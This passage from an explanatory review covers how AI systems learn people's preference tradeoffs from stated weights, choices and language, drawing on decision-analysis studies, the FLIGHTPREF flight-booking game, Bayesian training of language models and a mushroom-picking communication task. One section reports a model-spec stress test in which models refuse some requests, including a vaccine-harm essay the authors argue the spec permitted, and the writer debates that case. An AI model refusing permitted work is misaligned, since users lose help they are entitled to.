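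Suppose the traveller says that avoiding a stop is "slightly more important" to her than saving $100. The assistant would value avoiding a stop at $300 on the usual scale and at $150 on the balanced scale, which happens to be close to her true $140. The phrase doesn't show which conversion is right, so a careful learner would have to treat both values as possible.

Asking for numbers doesn't fully solve the problem. Pöyhönen found that people tend to start from whatever number the method suggests and move away from it in roughly even steps. If a method gives 10 points to the least important feature, a person might rate four features 10, 20, 40 and 70. If it instead gives 100 points to the most important feature, the same person might answer 70, 80, 90 and 100. Both answers put the features in the same order, but the top feature is seven times as important as the bottom one in the first answer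 and less than one and a half times as important in the second.

The numbers in these answers therefore mostly convey a ranking. A learner that took them literally would be certain of a ratio the speaker never meant to give, which is worse than staying uncertain about it.

### Importance depends on the range

The word "important" causes a second problem, even for people who choose their numbers carefully. Decision analysts usually rescale each feature so that the worst available option scores 0 and the best scores 1. A weight then measures how much it matters to go from worst to best on that feature, so it should depend on the gap between them.

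The traveller's weights are −1 for every $100 of fare and −1.4 for every stop. On a route where fares run from $200 to $600 and flights have up to two stops, fares can change her score by up to 4 and stops by up to 2.8, so she should give price 59% of the total weight and stops 41%. On a route where fares run only from $300 to $350, fares can change her score by at most 0.5, so she should give price 15% and stops 85%. She would pay $140 to avoid a stop on either route.

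If she instead tells the assistant "about 60% price, 40% stops" for the second route because she thinks of herself that way, the assistant will conclude that avoiding a stop is worth less than $20 to her.

Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) tested whether people make this adjustment in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*. When the ranges changed, people adjusted their weights less than the theory requires. The shortfall was smaller with a regression procedure than when people stated ratios directly. Von Nitzsch and Weber also devised an index of range sensitivity, on which 0 means no adjustment and 1 means exactly the right adjustment. Monat (2009) reports in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* that participants in the 1993 study averaged 0.34.

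Monat lists similar results going back to 1976. In five of six experiments by Beattie and Baron, the weights people gave didn't change with the range at all. The exception used made-up scales that participants couldn't relate to anything they knew, which suggests that people normally bring their own idea of a typical range. Stewart and Ely, whose participants assessed pollution controls, suspected that the weights they collected expressed "general values or attitudes toward the criteria, not specific tradeoffs among them." On that reading, a traveller who says that price is very important to her is describing her general attitude to price, and an assistant would be wrong to treat her statement as the rate at which she would trade money for other things.

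Swing weighting is the usual remedy. The analyst asks the person to imagine an option that is worst on every feature, then asks which feature she would most like to improve to its best level. That improvement, or swing, gets 100 points, and she rates the others against it. On the route with the wide range of fares, the traveller would first cut the fare from $600 to $200. Removing two stops is worth 70% as much to her, so she would give it 70 points. The assistant can then compute that removing two stops is worth 70% of $400, or $280, which is $140 per stop.

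In tradeoff weighting, people go further and state a point of indifference. For example, the traveller might give the price at which she would like a nonstop flight exactly as much as a $300 flight with one stop. In *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, Fischer (1995) compared both methods with direct questions about importance. According to Monat, the index was 0.12 for direct questions, 0.62 for swing weighting and between 0.63 and 0.78 for tradeoff weighting. Fischer's explanation was that people consider ranges to the extent that a question makes them compare amounts of one feature with amounts of another.

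This helps explain why actions might seem to convey tradeoffs better than words. A person choosing between a $420 nonstop flight and a $300 flight with one stop has to compare amounts, because each option has a specific price and number of stops, but she can easily describe her preferences without making that comparison. A well-designed question requires the same comparison and is answered in words. The answer "I would pay up to $140 to avoid a stop" has no range problem, since it gives both the amount of money and the number of stops.

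Swing weighting still falls short of the full adjustment, and Monat argues that the shortfall can lead to bad decisions. In his example, a car buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and gives fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The three cars cost $16,100, $16,000 and $15,900, and the most expensive one is the best on everything else. If the buyer ignores the narrow range of prices, the cheapest car wins easily. Monat then recalculates the weights using a sensitivity of 0.62, which Fischer found for swing weighting. The cheapest car still wins, by 5.07 points to 4.94, although it costs only $200 less than the most expensive one.

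His own remedy is to keep people's importance weights and change the scale. The buyer says which prices would deserve 0 and 10 out of 10, drawing on everything she has seen or can imagine, and the analyst places the three cars between those points. The cars then get nearly identical scores for price. This fits how people seem to use the word "important", but it relies on them having stable extremes in mind, and von Nitzsch and Weber didn't find that weights based on an intuitive range were any better.

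Different ways of asking people for weights still give different answers. Von Winterfeldt, Eppel and Borcherding had 200 people weight the features of possible nuclear waste sites in the United States by four methods, including swing weighting, tradeoff weighting and "pricing out", which expresses each feature's worth in money. Pöyhönen cites this as one of several studies in which methods that should have agreed did not. She thinks that no method is superior, and that analysts should combine methods and let people react to the results as they go.

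### Evidence that people know their own weights

When researchers have compared the weights people state with the choices they make, the stated weights have often fit the choices well, even though the points above suggest that a learner should distrust them.

In the self-explicated approach, market researchers ask respondents how much each feature matters to them. The main alternative, conjoint analysis, infers these weights instead. Researchers also tested a combination of the two, using stated weights to find each respondent's most important features and then running a conjoint study on only those features. The stated weights alone predicted preferences slightly better than the combination did, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. Netzer and Srinivasan later developed a web-based version of the self-explicated approach that adapts its questions to each respondent.

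This result counts against the idea that words convey tradeoffs badly, but it doesn't show that the stated weights were accurate. Wrong weights can still produce a correct prediction, because an error in the value of avoiding a stop changes the assistant's bookings only at some fare differences.

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) compared the weights people said they had given to features with the weights estimated from their choices. They recruited 300 people for each of three studies. Each person made 100 choices between two options that differed on nine features, and then reported how much weight they had given each feature. The options were rental homes in two studies, with features such as size and nearby traffic, and real films in the third, where participants had to watch the trailer of one they had picked.

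Unlike most earlier researchers, they didn't assume that everyone adds up all the features. Their software also fitted several shortcuts, such as deciding on one feature alone, and found that only 40% of participants used the full weighted sum. If a researcher fits the wrong model, a person who accurately reports a shortcut will look mistaken.

The correlation between each participant's nine reported weights and the nine estimated ones averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report and involves no tradeoff. Without single-feature participants, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 for homes, and 0.52 for films.

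These results surprised experts. Morris and colleagues described the study of homes to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted a higher value. Senior faculty gave the lowest predictions, averaging 0.32.

Participants might have worked out their weights by looking back at their own choices, as an outsider would. To test this, the researchers showed other people all 100 of a participant's choices and paid them to estimate that participant's weights accurately. These observers' estimates were less accurate than the participants' own, with average correlations 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films. A preference learner could therefore have learned more about a person's weights by asking than these observers learned from 100 choices.

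However, the observers were people, and software can extract far more from a hundred choices. The study relies on this, because it treats the weights that the software estimated from the choices as the correct answer. It can therefore show how close words come to actions, but not whether words do better. If a participant's report was right and the estimate was off, the gap would count as the participant's error.

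Reported weights can also have the wrong ratios even when they correlate highly with the actual weights. Suppose someone's weights on three features are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, and she reports 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. The correlation is perfect, but the ratio between the largest and smallest weights has shrunk from 4 to 1.6. Pöyhönen found the same kind of distortion when people started from 100 points and worked down. Morris and colleagues also measured the average gap between reported and estimated weights, which was about 0.13 for homes and 0.21 for films on a scale from −1 to 1. For features with weights of 0.8 and 0.4, errors of 0.13 in opposite directions would turn a ratio of 2 into either 1.3 or 3.4. People evidently know which features matter to them and roughly how much, but a traveller with this level of self-knowledge might still put the value of avoiding a stop at $90 or at $240.

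The conditions also favoured accurate reports. Participants knew from the start to pay attention to how they chose, and they reported their weights just after making 100 choices. Hauser, Dong and Ding argue in *Self-Reflection and Articulated Consumer Preferences* that the preferences consumers express in interviews and focus groups depend on whether they first did tasks that made them reflect. A customer who types what she wants into a chat window has done no such tasks.

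Self-knowledge also seems weaker in some domains. *Parental rights or parental wrongs* studied parents' choices between schools. In 16% of 2,828 choices, parents' stated weights would have led to a different school from the weights inferred from their choices. Parents also rated how important each feature was to them, but these ratings had an average correlation of only 0.39 with the inferred weights. That figure isn't directly comparable with those for homes and films, because it measures whether parents who rate a feature highly give it more weight than other parents do. Still, both sets of weights led to the same school in the other 84% of choices, which is another sign that rough weights are often good enough.

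### Principles without exchange rates

Companies that train language models face the traveller's problem on a larger scale. They write a document, called a model specification or constitution, that describes how a model should behave, and they use it to produce training signals. One principle might be that the model should assume users mean well, and another that it should avoid helping anyone cause harm. Each principle names a feature and gives its direction. When two principles conflict, the right behaviour depends on how much of one to give up for the other, and the document may not specify this.

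Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for such gaps using requests that force a choice between two values. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that researchers had found in real conversations with Anthropic's Claude models, and had language models write a request for each pair. They then added versions in which the user strongly favors one of the two values. In one example, a user about to address the company's board wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to the cloud will "definitely" halve IT costs. The assistant has to weigh following the user's instructions against the good of the business.

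Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each of the two values. Over 220,000 of the more than 300,000 scenarios produced a significant disagreement between at least two models, and over 70,000 produced substantial disagreement across most of them. When they disagreed, the models often divided by company. For instance, Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, while OpenAI's models more often expressed efficiency.

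These counts don't measure how often models disagree in ordinary use, since the researchers designed the requests to be difficult. They also don't prove that vague principles caused the disagreement, because the four companies use different documents and training data. A comparison of the five models from OpenAI, which had published a detailed specification for all of them, is more informative. Three judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3) decided by majority whether each answer complied with the specification, so o3 was also judging its own answers. All five models failed to comply in 1.1% of a random sample of scenarios, and in 5.1% of the scenarios where they disagreed strongly with one another.

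If the rules are clear and five models give very different answers, at least one answer should be acceptable, so when every answer breaks a rule, the rules may be impossible to satisfy together. Zhang and colleagues found cases like this among requests for information that could be dangerous but also has legitimate research uses. Helping went against the safety principles, and refusing went against the instruction to assume good intentions.

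In other cases the specification allowed too much. One user in a dangerous area asked how to build tools for self-defence. All the OpenAI models declined to explain how to make a gun from household items, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. The judges passed all of these answers, so the specification did not distinguish the more helpful ones from the rest.

The judge models agreed with one another only 68% to 77% of the time, depending on the pair. In one case, they disagreed about a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change at the parent's request. One judge accepted it because everything in it was true, while another rejected it as inaccurate because it left out well-established theories. Here the judges disagreed about what "factual" means as well as how much it should count, so unstated weights explain only part of the disagreement.

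The researchers suggest that clearer definitions and more examples would help. An example in a specification works much like a choice from a menu: it shows which consideration takes priority in one case, which sets a limit on the tradeoff. In one example from OpenAI's specification, the model writes a business plan for a tobacco company without raising moral concerns. When a user requested an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, all of OpenAI's models refused. Zhang and colleagues take the tobacco example to mean that the models should have written the essay. The comparison is debatable, since a tobacco company's business plan can be entirely truthful and it is hard to see how that essay could be. A single example doesn't settle whether the models should write the essay, just as one booking at a gap of $120 doesn't show what the traveller would do at $160.

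## Learning from a request and from the option it names

A customer who asks for "the JetBlue flight" describes something she likes and also picks out a flight with a particular fare, arrival time and number of stops. A learner that can see the available flights can therefore use the request both as a description and as evidence of a choice. Lin and colleagues built such a learner in 2022, and its results led to their conjecture about actions and tradeoffs.

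Earlier systems mostly used language to work out which action the person wanted, then applied inverse reinforcement learning to the action alone. This loses information. Suppose a customer asks for "the JetBlue flight," which is also the most expensive one on the screen. A system that learns only from the choice of flight can't tell whether the customer likes JetBlue or likes high fares. A person would guess JetBlue, because the customer could have said "the expensive flight" and didn't.

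### Why someone says "the JetBlue flight"

The learner starts from a model of the speaker. This gives the probability that a customer with weights w, looking at menu M, will type the utterance u:

P(u | w, M) = α P_action(u | w, M) + (1 − α) P_reward(u | w)

P_action describes a customer who only wants the assistant to book the right flight this time, while P_reward describes one who wants to explain her preferences so that the assistant does well in future. P_reward leaves out the menu because her preferences don't depend on which flights are on sale. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two aims, and Lin and colleagues call it the speaker's nearsightedness.

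To calculate P_action, the learner imagines the customer picking a flight x and then finding words for it:

P_action(u | w, M) = Σ P_refer(u | x, M) × P(x | w, M), with the sum over every flight x in M.

Here P(x | w, M) is the noisy choice model. The researchers set β to infinity, so the customer always asks for the flight that scores highest. P_refer is the probability that she would use the words u to refer to flight x. The learner computes P_refer using a simpler program, the base listener, which predicts which flight a request refers to. P_refer is high if u would lead the base listener to x. For example, "the JetBlue flight" is a good way to refer to a flight if it is the only JetBlue flight on the menu, but a poor one if there are three.

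The learner then inverts the speaker model with Bayes' rule:

P(w | u, M) ∝ P(u | w, M) × P(w)

Suppose the menu has a JetBlue flight at $500, a Delta flight at $300 and an American flight at $200. The learner considers four kinds of customer equally likely. "The JetBlue flight" and "the expensive flight" both refer only to the $500 flight, so a customer who wants it uses each phrase half the time. The P_reward figures are made up, and α is 0.5, the value Lin and colleagues used.

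| What the customer likes | P_action | P_reward | Average of the two | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JetBlue | 50% | 80% | 65% | 45% |
| JetBlue and, less strongly, low fares | 50% | 60% | 55% | 38% |
| High fares | 50% | 0% | 25% | 17% |
| Low fares | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With α at 1, the learner would use only the flight and give the top three rows equal probability. With α at 0, it would use only the words and rule out the customer who likes high fares, even though she might have said "JetBlue" just to point out the flight. The mixture gives her a low but nonzero probability.

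Although the request contains no figure, the learner can infer a tradeoff from the price of the flight it names. If a customer who likes low fares at all asks for a $500 JetBlue flight when an American one costs $200, flying JetBlue is worth more than $300 to her. The learner gets this limit only from P_action, which is zero for a customer who would pay just $250 extra for JetBlue, because she would have asked for the American flight. P_reward hardly distinguishes her from a customer who would pay $400 extra, because the two might describe their tastes in the same words.

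### The flight game

To collect real requests, Lin and colleagues paired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, as customer and assistant in a game called FLIGHTPREF. Only the customer saw the weights on eight features, such as airline, price and number of stops. The game drew each weight at random from −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

Each game had six rounds. In the first, both players saw three flights and the customer described the one she wanted. In every later round they saw three new flights, and the assistant could either book one or ask for another description. A correct booking earned the pair 25 points, asking lost them 20, and a wrong booking lost them 100. Workers received $4 for six games plus 20 cents for every 25 points, so customers had a reason to say things that would help in later rounds as well as the current one.

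The researchers collected 2,568 utterances in 813 games, about three per game. Some were useful for only one round, like "i like the flight that is $64". Others covered several airlines, the price and the number of stops in one message. Many combined the two approaches.

Lin and colleagues kept the 91 highest-scoring games for testing and trained the base listener and P_reward on the rest. Both used BERT, a language model released in 2018. To estimate how likely a customer was to type a phrase, the speaker model needed a list of other things she might have typed. The researchers built this list from short utterances in the training games that contained no digits, so the learner never compared a customer's words with a sentence that stated an amount, such as "I'd pay $140 to avoid a stop".

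### Words did better than the flights they named

After each utterance, the learner updated its probabilities and took the average of the candidate weights as its estimate. The researchers then generated 1,000 random menus of three flights and measured how often the best flight under this estimate was also the best under the customer's true weights. They call this rate held-out accuracy, and random guessing would score 33%.

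| Learner | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| Flights only (α = 1) | 52.8% |
| Words only (α = 0) | 57.8% |
| Both (α = 0.5) | 59.1% |
| Better of the two single learners in each round | 62.9% |

Lin and colleagues also calculated how well a learner would do if it were given the exact values of some of the eight weights and no information about the others. It would score 43.0% with one weight, 51.5% with two, 60.2% with three and 64.7% with four. The combined learner therefore did slightly worse than one given three weights.

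The words-only learner beat the flights-only learner by five points, which is evidence against the idea that actions are the better guide. Using both words and flights added only another 1.3 points, although the difference was statistically significant.

Much of the benefit of learning from words came from modelling how the speaker chose them. Two other versions inferred the weights directly from an utterance, without calculating how likely each customer was to choose those words over others. They scored 53.6% and 52.7%, compared with 59.1% for the full learner. This calculation also takes into account what a customer leaves out. If she hated Delta, she would probably have mentioned it, so a request that doesn't mention Delta is some evidence that she doesn't hate it.

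The 62.9% score comes from a benchmark that no real assistant could match, because it uses the customer's true weights to select one learner in each round. The benchmark shows that customers used language differently. The flights-only learner had its biggest advantage on brief requests like "the cheaper the better", and the words-only learner had its biggest on a long message in which a customer rejected Delta and American, asked for JetBlue or Southwest, and said she enjoyed long stopovers.

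With α fixed at 0.5, the learner treats these messages alike. A better learner would adjust α to the message, but the right value isn't always clear. Someone who types "i like the cheap jetblue flight" might like JetBlue in general, or might just be using the airline's name to identify a cheap flight.

### Words early, flights later

Over the course of a game, the combined learner's lead over the flights-only learner was generally largest after the first few utterances and then shrank. Its lead over the words-only learner generally grew, and was statistically significant only with five or more utterances.

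Lin and colleagues attribute this to what customers chose to mention. Customers tended to name the features they felt most strongly about, which is the most useful information at first, but they kept naming the same ones in later rounds. If a customer asks for JetBlue in the first round and again in the fourth, her second request adds little information. But the JetBlue flight she wants in the fourth round and the two flights she turns down all have new prices, arrival times and numbers of stops. Each choice therefore gives evidence about all eight weights, including those for features she never mentions.

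The learner could still have learned from more choices when the game ended after six rounds. Eight weights with five possible values each make 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations, so identifying one of them takes about 18.6 bits. A choice among three flights provides at most log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, so six choices provide at most 9.5. Even if every choice cut the remaining combinations to a third, 536 would remain after six rounds, and the learner would need at least 12 rounds to find the right one.

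A single sentence can convey far more than a single choice. If a customer says she likes an airline, the number of possible weights on it falls from five to two, which conveys log₂(5/2), or 1.32 bits. A customer who says she likes JetBlue and Southwest and dislikes Delta and American conveys 5.3 bits, while three choices could convey at most 4.8. But once she has said whether she likes or dislikes each feature she cares about, she can add more only by saying how strongly she feels about each, which customers seldom did.

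There is little evidence for the later part of this pattern. Lin and colleagues had fewer than 25 test cases with five utterances and fewer than 25 with six, so they combined the two groups. Those cases also come from games in which the assistant kept asking for help, possibly because the customer's earlier messages were unclear. If so, words would look weaker in long games than they would be with a clearer speaker.

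### An action the learner had to guess

Customers never clicked on a flight, so the flights-only learner depended on the base listener to infer which one they wanted. The base listener's best guess was right only 74% of the time.

To see how much the base listener's errors mattered, Lin and colleagues skipped every round in which it was wrong. This raised the combined learner's lead over the words-only learner after six utterances from two points to six. They also suggest letting users click on the flight they want as well as describing it. Clicks would probably add more than this result shows, because skipping a round removes a wrong choice without supplying the right one.

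So the five-point lead of words over flights comes from comparing words with a partly garbled version of the actions. That comparison is fair for an assistant that only receives messages, but it doesn't show whether a customer's messages would work better than her clicks.

In other ways, the game favored language. Customers could read their weights off the screen, whereas real customers have to work out what they want before they can describe it. The test games were also the ones in which the pairs had communicated best. Even so, customers who tried to describe their preferences in full left the tradeoffs unclear. Since they could see their weights, they must have described them vaguely or left some out.

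Held-out accuracy is also not very sensitive to tradeoffs. About two-thirds of the 18.6 bits specify whether each feature is good, bad or irrelevant, and the rest specify whether its weight is strong or weak. If the features varied independently and by similar amounts, a learner that got every direction right but weighted all the relevant features equally would pick the right flight roughly 85% of the time. No learner in the study came close to 85%, so the scores mostly reflect how well each learned which features the customer liked and disliked.

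Lin and colleagues thought the late advantage of actions was especially clear in their game because it had few features and few possible actions. This suggests that the advantage would be smaller in larger domains, but their conjecture, which they didn't test, predicts that it would be larger.

### Language models that see the choices

In a later study, Qiu and five co-authors adapted FLIGHTPREF so that the assistant sees which flight the user prefers in every round but receives no description of the user's tastes. The 624 simulated users cover every combination of five weight values on four features, except the one in which the user cares about none of the features. Each user always prefers the highest-scoring flight. After each round, the researchers tested the assistant on 100 new menus.

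A learner that applied Bayes' rule exactly picked the right flight 58% of the time after one choice and 81% after five. It couldn't do much better, because identifying one of 624 users takes 9.3 bits and five choices provide at most 7.9. Language models without special training were much less accurate.

| Assistant | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 38% |
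| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Ideal learner | 58% | 81% |

Most models learned little after the first round, although Llama 3 70B improved by 13 points. The people in the table were 720 online participants who played the assistant for 48 of the simulated users. They improved more than most of the models but fell well short of the ideal learner. In one example, the user wanted an early departure and didn't care about price, but most participants kept recommending the cheapest flight.

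Gemma 2 9B still scored 37% after 30 rounds instead of five. Asking it to reason step by step gave 39%, and replacing the flight descriptions with plain numbers gave 36%.

They also gave Gemma a written summary of the ideal learner's estimate of the user's preferences. Gemma no longer had to infer anything from choices, but it scored only 38%. So besides having trouble reading actions, it also failed to apply preferences it received in words.

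Gemma had learned more from the choices than its recommendations showed. The researchers asked it questions such as "on a scale of 1 to 5, what is my preference for price?" and used ordinary software to calculate the best flight from its answers. This scored 48%, compared with 37% when Gemma recommended flights itself. With the written summary, it scored 62%. An assistant built on such a model would do better if the model estimated the weights and a separate program did the arithmetic.

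Much better models are now available, so these figures are a poor guide to what current systems can do. But they show that a language model can converse fluently about flights without learning much from the user's choices.

### Training on an ideal learner's guesses

Qiu and co-authors then trained three of the smaller models on each of two sets of example conversations. In one set, the assistant always recommended the flight the user preferred. In the other, it recommended the flight the ideal learner would have guessed at that point, which was often wrong in early rounds. The table gives accuracy after five rounds.

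| Model | Untrained | Trained on true choices | Trained on ideal guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

Training a model on the ideal learner's guesses works better than training it on the user's true choices, even though some of the guesses are wrong. After a single choice, the evidence doesn't determine what the user will prefer next, so a model trained on true choices has to imitate answers it couldn't have worked out. The ideal learner's guesses depend only on menus and choices that the model has also seen, and they change as these accumulate. The researchers had expected a model trained on these guesses to learn to stay uncertain.

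They also tested whether a few mistakes in the training examples help simply by stopping a model from memorising them. When they trained Gemma on true choices but replaced 40% of the recommendations with random wrong ones, it scored only 45%. Mistakes helped only when they were ones a learner could reasonably make with too little evidence.

The training also improved the models' accuracy on tasks it had not included. Gemma's accuracy rose from 37% to 66% on hotel recommendations, and from 54% to 73% on a simulated web shop with real products, where a user might want a machine-washable shirt. Training directly on the web shop gave 84%.

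The most recent test, from October 2026, supports the main comparison but isn't fully independent, because Tsvilodub and colleagues include two of the original authors and reused the models that Qiu and co-authors had trained. Gemma trained on ideal guesses again agreed with the ideal learner more often than Gemma trained on true choices, and the untrained version did little better than chance. Changing the order of the user's choices didn't significantly affect the trained models, as Bayes' rule requires. Making one choice random also had no significant effect, but making three random reduced their agreement with the ideal learner.

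Tsvilodub and colleagues also fitted probes, simple statistical models that use a language model's internal activity to estimate what that model has inferred about the user's weights. They then edited that activity to insert a different preference and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and otherwise stayed the same. Averaged over the two kinds of case, the model trained on ideal guesses was right 77% of the time, and the model trained on true choices was right 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

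Like the untrained Gemma, the model trained on true choices had learned more about the user from the choices than it used. When the researchers used the estimates from its probes to calculate the best flight separately, agreement with the ideal learner rose from 69% to 78%. The same procedure raised the other model's agreement only from 84% to 86%.

### When people rate their preferences and then choose

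The simulated users always chose flights consistent with their weights. To see how real users compare, Qiu and co-authors asked 500 people to rate their preferences for the four features from 1 to 5, then choose among three flights in each of five rounds. They told participants to choose consistently with their ratings.

The untrained models did well with these users from the start, because the models already assumed, correctly, that most people prefer cheap flights. The untrained models didn't improve with more choices, but the trained ones did. Those trained on ideal guesses outperformed the ideal learner, which assumes users never make mistakes.

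People's ratings matched their own flight choices only 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing, so a learner that relied on the ratings would have recommended the wrong flight two times out of five. Only 40% of participants chose in line with their ratings in at least four of the five rounds.

Some participants may have chosen carelessly, but the ratings can also express only a few tradeoffs. The researchers converted each rating into one of the five weights and applied it to a feature rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Fares ran from $100 to $1,000, and flights had up to two stops. Someone who strongly prefers low fares and strongly prefers nonstop flights therefore gets a weight of −1 on both, which makes two stops as bad as $900, or $450 per stop. If she prefers nonstop flights only mildly, the figure is $225 per stop. If she feels strongly about stops and mildly about fares,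 it is $900. A traveller who would pay $140 to avoid a stop can get no closer than $225 with any combination of ratings.

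## Telling a learner what to pick or what matters, as options increase

In the mushroom-picking task of *How to talk so AI will learn*, people can state every weight exactly, whereas ratings were too coarse to express the traveller's $140. Sumers and colleagues used the task to study whether a person should tell a learner which option to take or what makes options good.

Each mushroom has one of three colours and one of three textures, so there are six features and nine kinds of mushroom. A mushroom's value is the sum of the weights on its colour and texture.

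| | Spotted (+1) | Solid (0) | Striped (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green (+2) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Red (0) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Blue (−2) | −1 | −2 | −3 |

A speaker who knows these values sends one message to a listener who doesn't. The listener then visits one of 84 possible patches, each with three different mushrooms, and picks one mushroom. A listener who knew all the weights would average 1.75 points per patch, and one who picked at random would average zero.

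The speaker can choose among nine instructions, such as "take the spotted red mushroom", and 30 descriptions, such as "blue is −2", and may send a false description if it would help. A literal listener follows an instruction if the named mushroom is in the patch and otherwise picks at random. After a description, it takes the stated value as true and counts the other five features as zero on average, because they could be good or bad. It then picks a mushroom using the noisy choice model with β = 3.

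### One patch or many

The best message depends on how many picks the listener will make on the strength of it. This number is the horizon, H. The speaker can see the first patch but not the later ones, so the utility of a message u is

U(u) = (1/H) · present(u) + (1 − 1/H) · future(u)

Here, present(u) is the reward the speaker expects the listener to earn in the first patch after hearing u, and future(u) is the same quantity averaged over all 84 patches. Only the visible patch counts when the horizon is one, but it makes up just a tenth of the total when the horizon is ten. For the traveller, the horizon is one if she wants a single booking and perhaps fifty if the assistant will handle her flights for a year.

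Instructions help little in later patches because any one kind of mushroom appears in only a third of them. A listener told to take the spotted red mushroom earns 1 point in those patches and slightly less than zero in the rest, for an average of 0.25. A listener told "Green is +2" benefits in all 64 patches that contain something green and earns 1.28 on average.

Suppose the first patch contains a spotted red mushroom worth 1, a solid blue one worth −2 and a striped blue one worth −3. The formula then gives the following average rewards per patch.

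| Message | First patch | Later patches | H = 1 | H = 2 | H = 4 | H = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red mushroom" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| "Blue is −2" | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| "Green is +2" | −1.33 | 1.28 | −1.33 | −0.03 | 0.62 | 1.02 |

If the listener will make only one pick, naming the mushroom to take is best by a small margin. For two to eight picks, the best message is "blue is −2", which steers the listener away from both bad mushrooms in this patch and remains useful afterwards. From nine picks on, the speaker should say "green is +2". The first patch has nothing green in it, so the listener will pick at random and probably do badly there, but its later picks will more than make up for the loss.

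The same shift appears when the simulation covers all 84 starting patches. Speakers limited to instructions do better than those limited to descriptions at short horizons, but worse at long ones. Using an earlier version of the model, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) found in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* that simulated speakers who could send both kinds of message used only descriptions once the horizon was longer than two.

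### Larger patches

In a patch of three mushrooms, a description does nearly as well as an instruction, even for a single pick, because it can usually single out the best mushroom. A description fails to do this when the best mushroom shares its colour with one alternative and its texture with the other. In a patch with spotted green, solid green and spotted red mushrooms, for example, "green is +2" and "spotted is +1" each leave two candidates. This happens in only nine of the 84 patches.

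If a patch contains all nine mushrooms, the spotted green one shares its colour with two others and its texture with two more, so describing the value of one feature can't single it out. A listener who hears "green is +2" will pick one of the three green mushrooms and earn about 2 points on average, while one told to take the spotted green mushroom will earn 3. In simulations by Sumers and colleagues, speakers used instructions more often in larger patches, and the relative value of instructions at short horizons also rose with patch size.

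This partly fits Lin and colleagues' conjecture that actions help more as the number of possible actions grows. But the instruction does better here because the listener obeys it. A literal listener who takes the spotted green mushroom on request learns nothing about the weight on green or on spots. Having more options makes an instruction more useful for the current decision, whereas the conjecture is about what a learner can apply to other decisions.

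In the largest patches, an instruction can also outperform a description over a long horizon, but only because the task has so few kinds of mushroom. The next table is based on the assumption that later patches are as large as the first.

| Mushrooms per patch | Chance that a patch contains spotted green | "Take the spotted green mushroom", later patches | "Green is +2", later patches |
|---|---|---|---|
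| 3 | 33% | 0.75 | 1.28 |
| 5 | 56% | 1.50 | 1.84 |
| 7 | 78% | 2.25 | 1.98 |
| 9 | 100% | 3.00 | 1.99 |

If there are nine kinds of mushroom and every patch contains seven of them, the listener will keep seeing the kind the speaker named. An airline passenger can't count on a named flight in the same way, so "Book the 9:40 nonstop" stops being useful once that flight's fare changes or it disappears from the timetable, however many other flights are listed.

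A learner could instead treat the instruction as a choice and infer the weights from it. A larger menu would give it more inequalities, but not necessarily more information about tradeoffs. If the speaker prefers a solid green mushroom to a spotted red one, her choice reveals a tradeoff, because green over red must matter more to her than spotted over solid. With all nine mushrooms available, she takes the spotted green one, which has both the best colour and the best texture. That choice reveals which colour and texture she likes most, but not how much of one she would give up for the other. Flight menus rarely include an option that is best on everything, since airlines tend to charge more for better flights. A long list of flights is therefore more likely to force a tradeoff than a large patch of mushrooms.

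### Reading an instruction as a choice

A pragmatic listener infers the reward weights behind a message. Like Lin and colleagues' learner, it applies Bayes' rule to a model of the speaker, who here is more likely to send messages with higher utility. Suppose she says "take the spotted red mushroom" when the other two mushrooms are blue. That message makes sense mainly under weights that make red or spots attractive or blue unattractive. If the next patch has no spotted red mushroom, the pragmatic listener can still look for red or spots and avoid blue, while the literal listener picks at random.

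How far a listener should generalise from an instruction depends on the horizon the speaker had in mind. If she was thinking only of the current patch, she may have named the spotted red mushroom because the alternatives were terrible. A listener who thinks her advice covers the next ten patches will conclude that spotted red is one of the best kinds. In the simulations in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, listeners that made this mistake did worse than the literal listener.

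To avoid it, Sumers and colleagues had the listener infer the horizon along with the weights:

P(w | u, M) ∝ P(w) × Σ P(u | w, M, H) P(H), with the sum over the possible horizons.

Here M is the patch the speaker could see. The listener starts by treating horizons of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 as equally likely. It then updates these probabilities based on the kind of message, because speakers with short horizons tend to give instructions and speakers with long ones tend to give descriptions. An assistant built this way would treat "Book the 9:40 nonstop" mostly as a request about today and "I hate changing planes" as a lasting preference, without the traveller having to say which she meant.

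### Advice for imaginary tourists

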